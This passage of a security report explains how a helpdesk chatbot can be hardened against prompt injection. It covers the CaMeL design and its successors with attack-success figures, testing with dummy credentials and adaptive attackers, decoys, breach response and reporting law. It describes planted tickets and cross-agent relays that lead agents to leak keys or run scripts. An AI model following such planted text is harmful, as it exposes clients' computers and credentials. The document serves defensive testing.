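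CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planner is given the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The reader receives the untrusted text and answers narrow questions about it, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks rules before each tool call. If the receptionist asks about the appointment software, the planner might write a program that searches the tickets, has the reader extract a workaround and puts it in the reply. A planted ticket can produce a bad workaround, but it can't add a search for setup scripts, because the planner never receives the ticket's text.

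However, CaMeL treats the user's own request as trusted. A dishonest employee could still write to the planner directly, so Tarnbrook would still need its checks in code. CaMeL would not make a key in the planner's system prompt any safer.

The main drawback is unfinished work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. They compared ordinary agents, agents that each ran CaMeL, and their own version, multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

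| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL lowered models' scores by 21.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, which could be due to chance with 112 tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models lose less, but the trend is uneven, since Fable 5 lost more under plain CaMeL than the much older GPT-4.1.

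Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any results. Sometimes a tool's reply showed the need for another step that the program didn't include. This is a serious drawback for a helpdesk, because finding a fault usually means using one result to decide what to check next. A chatbot that only answers questions and resets passwords would be affected much less.

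The researchers also attacked the agents, with 949 tests per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no measurable protection on this test. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in larger trials. CaMeL's protection against planted text should depend much less on the attacker's wording than a model's own resistance does, which is the best argument for accepting CaMeL's drawbacks.

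The few attacks that got past plain CaMeL all had one agent copy planted text into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated the text as a trusted request. A company might create the same gap by having a ticket-sorting chatbot pass jobs to a separate RMM agent. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels and refusing any instruction that contains text from a tool.

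These tests ran without CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go, and such rules reduce task completion further. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that also plans first. Adding data-flow rules cut successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the runs stopped because the rules wouldn't let untrusted text supply a value to a more trusted tool. A helpdesk chatbot needs to pass such a value whenever it reads a computer's name in a ticket and looks it up in the console. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss from such rules grows with the number of tool calls in a task.

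Other successors try to lower the price or widen the use:

- *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover after the rules block a step. It recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts and completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, on a different set of tests from the others.
- *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks a plan before it runs, using a formal language for rules about the order of events. Tarnbrook could use such a rule to require that an approval always comes before a script.
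- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes the whole plan with its branches in advance, and a separate model looks at the screen.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents remain useful only if they can change their plans, and accepts that untrusted text can then influence the new plan. Nobody seems to have found a way to avoid this trade-off.

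Partial copies of CaMeL may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that only checked commands before they ran, which barely changed the attack success rate. Progent, a different system that limits an agent's tool calls, cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, gave the only measurable improvement, but adaptive attackers had already broken it in Nasr and colleagues' study. *INFUSE* limits these findings to its own adaptations, so they aren't evidence against full CaMeL. They are a good reason to ask vendors of "CaMeL-style" products which parts of the design they include.

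Tarnbrook probably doesn't need CaMeL yet. Its chatbot does a few routine jobs, and a developer can write the steps for each by hand, which gives much of the same protection. CaMeL would be worth adopting if the chatbot had to plan longer jobs from material that strangers can write.

### Tarnbrook's chatbot, redesigned

| Part | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Who can chat | Anyone who reaches a client's support page | Employees who have signed in |
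| Text the model reads | All articles and every client's tickets | Articles that staff have checked, and the status of the employee's own tickets |
| RMM login | One service account for all 40 clients | Two accounts per client, one to read and one to repair, with keys in the vault |
| RMM tool | Any script on any computer | A status check and three fixed repairs, on the employee's own computer |
| Remote access | Standing passwords in records and notes | A 15-minute code for one computer |
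| Outgoing messages | Updates on any open ticket | The chat and the employee's own tickets, after an output filter |
| Risky actions | The model decides | A technician approves the exact request |

The receptionist signs in and asks about the appointment program. The model finds the article, and the status check shows that last night's update reached her computer. The model offers one of the three repairs, restarting the program, and the code confirms that the computer is hers before the vault adds the key. Getting her answer takes about as long as before, and she doesn't see the extra steps.

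The outsider who files a planted ticket can't influence the model, because the model doesn't read that ticket. A dishonest employee can still talk to the model directly and may get it to ignore every rule in its prompt. With complete control of the model, they could restart a program or run one of the other two repairs on their own computer, up to the daily limit. They couldn't use it to run a script on the law firm's server, because no tool accepts that request.

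Some employees will get worse service. The chatbot can no longer use another practice's tickets to recognize a fault that many people have, so a technician has to spot the pattern and write an article. Unusual problems go to a person more often, and a new repair has to wait until a developer adds it to the list. Tarnbrook can measure the effect by counting how many chats end with a technician, and add the most common requests to the list one at a time.

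The vault and the checking code now have the power the model used to have, so an ordinary flaw in either could expose every client. SimpleHelp's missing signature check was a flaw of this kind. Tarnbrook should keep both programs small, put them on a network that outsiders can't reach, and have someone other than their author review them.

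## How to test a helpdesk chatbot and respond to a leaked credential

Tarnbrook's redesign depends on two testable claims, that no credential reaches the model and that no tool accepts a request for another firm's computer. Testers can use dummy credentials, which look real but open nothing, so that the test transcripts don't become another place to steal real ones from.

### Planting dummy credentials

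Tarnbrook should plant a different dummy credential in each place where a real one might turn up, such as the system prompt, a knowledge-base article, an old ticket and a computer's RMM record, so that the tester can tell where a leaked one came from. Some dummies should have the format of a console API key and others should look like the passwords technicians type into tickets, since a filter that catches API keys may miss passwords.

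If the dummy credential doesn't leak, the result counts only if the dummy reached the model, just as the vault tests by Kenney and colleagues needed at least one request that succeeded. Tarnbrook should check the logged context to confirm that it included the article containing the dummy when the model replied. Each round should also include ordinary support requests, because a chatbot that refuses every request would pass the leak test but be useless.

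A simple way to detect leaks is to have the attacker submit the dummy credential at the end of each campaign. If the attacker has the right string, it leaked, whether in plain text, encoded or a few characters at a time. The tester shouldn't detect leaks with the same search that the output filter uses, which was the weakness of the Swept AI experiment.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't undone an earlier fix, but Tarnbrook also needs attackers who adapt. Because the Swept AI attacker broke one defence only at round 277, Tarnbrook should run several separate campaigns of a few hundred rounds each, some by a program and some by people who know how the defences work. After five campaigns without a leak, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 45%. Getting that upper limit below 10% takes 29 campaigns without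 a leak.

Tarnbrook can test the checks in ordinary code with less effort by leaving the model out. A tester signs in as the dental receptionist and sends requests straight to the checking code, asking for the law firm's computer, a script that isn't on the list, or one repair more than the daily limit. The code should refuse them every time. Passing these tests is stronger evidence than passing tests in the chat window, because the result still holds if an attacker gains complete control of the model. The tests take minutes to run, so Tarnbrook can repeat them whenever a developer changes the code.

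### A pass condition for each channel

Tarnbrook should write down its pass conditions before testing, as Kenney and colleagues did, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result afterwards. The conditions might look like this:

| Channel | What the tester tries | Pass condition | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Adaptive campaigns from an employee's account | The tester recovers no dummy, and no tool acts on anyone else's computer | Methods that nobody tried |
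| Ticket | A planted ticket, then an honest employee's question on the same subject | The planted ticket never enters the employee's context | Outside text that arrives another way, such as in a computer's name |
| Email | Forged senders, several senders, automatic replies and hidden text | No account action runs, and replies go only to the address on file | Messages from a genuine mailbox that an attacker has taken over |
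| Phone | A faked number, an imitated voice and guessed codes, some after failures in the chat | No reset without a registered device, and one shared count of failures | Staff who make exceptions on the human line |

Kenney and colleagues would also test error messages, retries, redirects, the chatbot's memory and handoffs between agents. For example, a tester can make a tool fail on purpose and read the error, or plant a dummy credential in one chat and look for it in another employee's chat the next day.

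A passed test applies only to the version that Tarnbrook tested. A new model, prompt, tool or batch of articles can change the result, and the provider of a hosted model may update it without any action by Tarnbrook. A short weekly test would catch large changes, and Tarnbrook should run a full round of tests before any release that gives the chatbot a new tool.

### Why a leak may leave no trace

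Security staff usually watch for failed logins, malware and unusual network connections, but a chatbot that reveals a password produces none of these. The question and the reply travel over the same encrypted connection as every other chat, and any tool calls come from an account that makes hundreds of them a day. The chat transcript may be the only evidence, and a support team that uses transcripts mainly to check quality may delete them after a few weeks.

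In the earlier example, the password from the old ticket leaked in August and still worked in September. If Tarnbrook deleted chats after 30 days, it might have no record of the leak by the time anyone looked. It should keep chat and tool records longer, perhaps a year, and restrict who can read them, because employees' chats contain personal details.

### Decoys, records and alerts

A decoy credential raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Tarnbrook could create a console account with no rights, leave its key in an old ticket, and have the console alert a technician to any attempt to log in with it. Employees have no reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare. The alarm works even if the chatbot encoded the key, since the thief has to decode it before trying it. Using a different decoy in each location shows which location leaked.

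A decoy key only catches a thief who tries it. If the chatbot can reach one real key and four decoys, a thief who tries them in random order will start with a decoy four times out of five, but may reach the real key seconds later. The alarm should therefore suspend the chatbot's tools automatically. Decoys work best once Tarnbrook has removed the real keys, because any key the chatbot then leaks is probably a decoy.

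Abuse of the chatbot's own tools doesn't set off a decoy, and the RMM log shows only that the service account ran a script. For each tool call, Tarnbrook's software should record who was signed in, which conversation led to the call, which tickets and articles were in the context, and whether the checks allowed it. It should also give each call a reference number that appears in the console's log, so a technician who finds a strange script can trace it to one chat. An alert on any conversation that touches more than one computer would catch much of this abuse.

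Another alert can flag replies containing text that looks like a secret, such as a long random string, though it will also flag serial numbers and licence keys. At 400 requests a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would give a technician about four false alarms, which is manageable. Like the secret scanners, this alert will miss many passwords. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern search could miss unfamiliar key formats. The alert should show only part of the matching text, or the alert log will become another store of credentials.

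The console's login records are the best place to catch a stolen key in use. The chatbot's key should only be used from the vault's network address, so a login with it from anywhere else is an emergency. Technicians' logins are harder to judge because people travel and work from home, so a login from a new country or at an unusual hour is a reason to phone the technician. Checking addresses won't catch an intruder who works through the chatbot, because those logins still come from the usual address.

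### The response, in order

Suppose that before the redesign, an alert at two in the morning shows that someone has logged in to the console from an unfamiliar address using the chatbot's key. That key gives access to all 3,000 computers.

1. Cut off the tool. Tarnbrook should disconnect the RMM tool in the software, because an instruction to the model may not hold. If the key leaked through the chatbot, its replacement could leak the same way. PowerDMARC's *What Happens When AI Chatbots Leak Internal Business Data?* advises companies not to wipe the account before they have saved the logs, so a colleague should start copying the chats, tool calls and console records to storage that the intruder can't reach.
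2. Revoke and replace the credential. Tarnbrook should check that the old key no longer works, then put a new one with narrower rights in a vault. If it can't tell which credential leaked, it should replace every one the chatbot could reach.
3. End open remote sessions. Many systems check a credential only when a session begins, so an intruder may stay connected after the key stops working. An administrator should close every session, including those of honest technicians, and remove any console accounts, keys or scheduled scripts that the intruder added.
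4. Check the managed computers. Technicians should start with the ones in the console's log and look for new accounts, remote-access programs and anything that starts at sign-in. Some remote-access programs run without installation, so they also need to check running programs and network connections. If the intruder had administrator rights on the console, the log may be incomplete and all 3,000 computers need checking. Where the intruder ran code, Tarnbrook should reinstall the computer and change any credentials stored on it.
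5. Search the conversation logs for other victims. The search should cover the leaked string, the attacker's account and any planted ticket, since the same ticket may have come up in other employees' chats.
6. Tell clients and regulators. Affected clients should hear as soon as Tarnbrook knows they are at risk, even if the earlier steps are unfinished.

A leaked RMM key should be revoked sooner than PowerDMARC, which sells email security, recommends, because an attacker can do more damage every minute the key works and revoking it destroys no evidence. PowerDMARC places the replacement of credentials fourth, after saving the evidence and working out what leaked. That order may suit a leaked document, which can't be recalled. Kenney and colleagues recommend practising revocation before an incident. Tarnbrook could time how long it takes to revoke a key after an alert at night, when the person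 who knows how may be asleep.

When an employee spots a password in a reply, Tarnbrook should save the chat first, then change the password. The employee may be inclined to delete the chat, but that leaves the password working and every other copy of it in place. It also destroys the best record of who asked for the password and what else they received.

### Telling clients

PowerDMARC recommends telling people what is confirmed, what is still under investigation and what they should do. It advises against claiming that nobody accessed the data until the evidence supports it. Logs that show only ordinary support work don't support that claim.

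The message may look like a scam, since it asks people to change passwords in a hurry. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults for Exclaimer, an email company, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Exclaimer recommends agreeing on a trusted channel in advance. Tarnbrook could phone each client's registered contact and invite that person to call back on the number in their contract.

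### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

In the EU and the UK, a company that decides how personal data is used generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. For most of the data on Tarnbrook's clients' computers, that company is the client, and Tarnbrook must tell the client about a breach without undue delay. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a position on 21 October that would relax the EU rules. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the deadline would become 96 hours and only high-risk breaches would need reporting, but this is still a proposal.

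The EU's NIS2 security law also applies to managed service providers above a certain size. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines "significant" for these providers. Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) explains that in the digital sectors a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data can count as significant. A leaked credential could therefore qualify even if no service went down. NIS2 works through national laws, and the Dutch one took effect only on 15 August 2026, so a provider should check the rules in each country where it operates.

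The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of digital products, so it would matter mainly to Tarnbrook's RMM vendor. The Act's duty to report vulnerabilities is already in force, according to Arthur Cox's *Data And Digital Podcast Series* (2026), with full compliance due by December 2027.

UK security law covers operators of essential services and certain digital providers, such as cloud platforms. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the Bill would add medium and large managed service providers. It would require a first incident notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Providers would also have to identify and inform affected customers. The Bill was not yet law in early December, and Business Quarter reports that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December. A separate plan, announced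 on 3 December, would make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). It would also bar hospitals, councils and schools from paying ransoms, which matters to providers that serve them.

No general US federal duty to report incidents currently covers a firm like Tarnbrook. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under review on 11 November, so reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies for now. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in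 early 2027 and cover information technology companies, with an exception for many small businesses.

Some US clients already have their own reporting deadlines. Listed companies must disclose an incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material, and cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to report to the Department of War, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes. State breach laws add duties, mostly where personal data is involved. Tarnbrook should list these deadlines for each client before an incident, along with any shorter ones in its contracts and cyber insurance policy.
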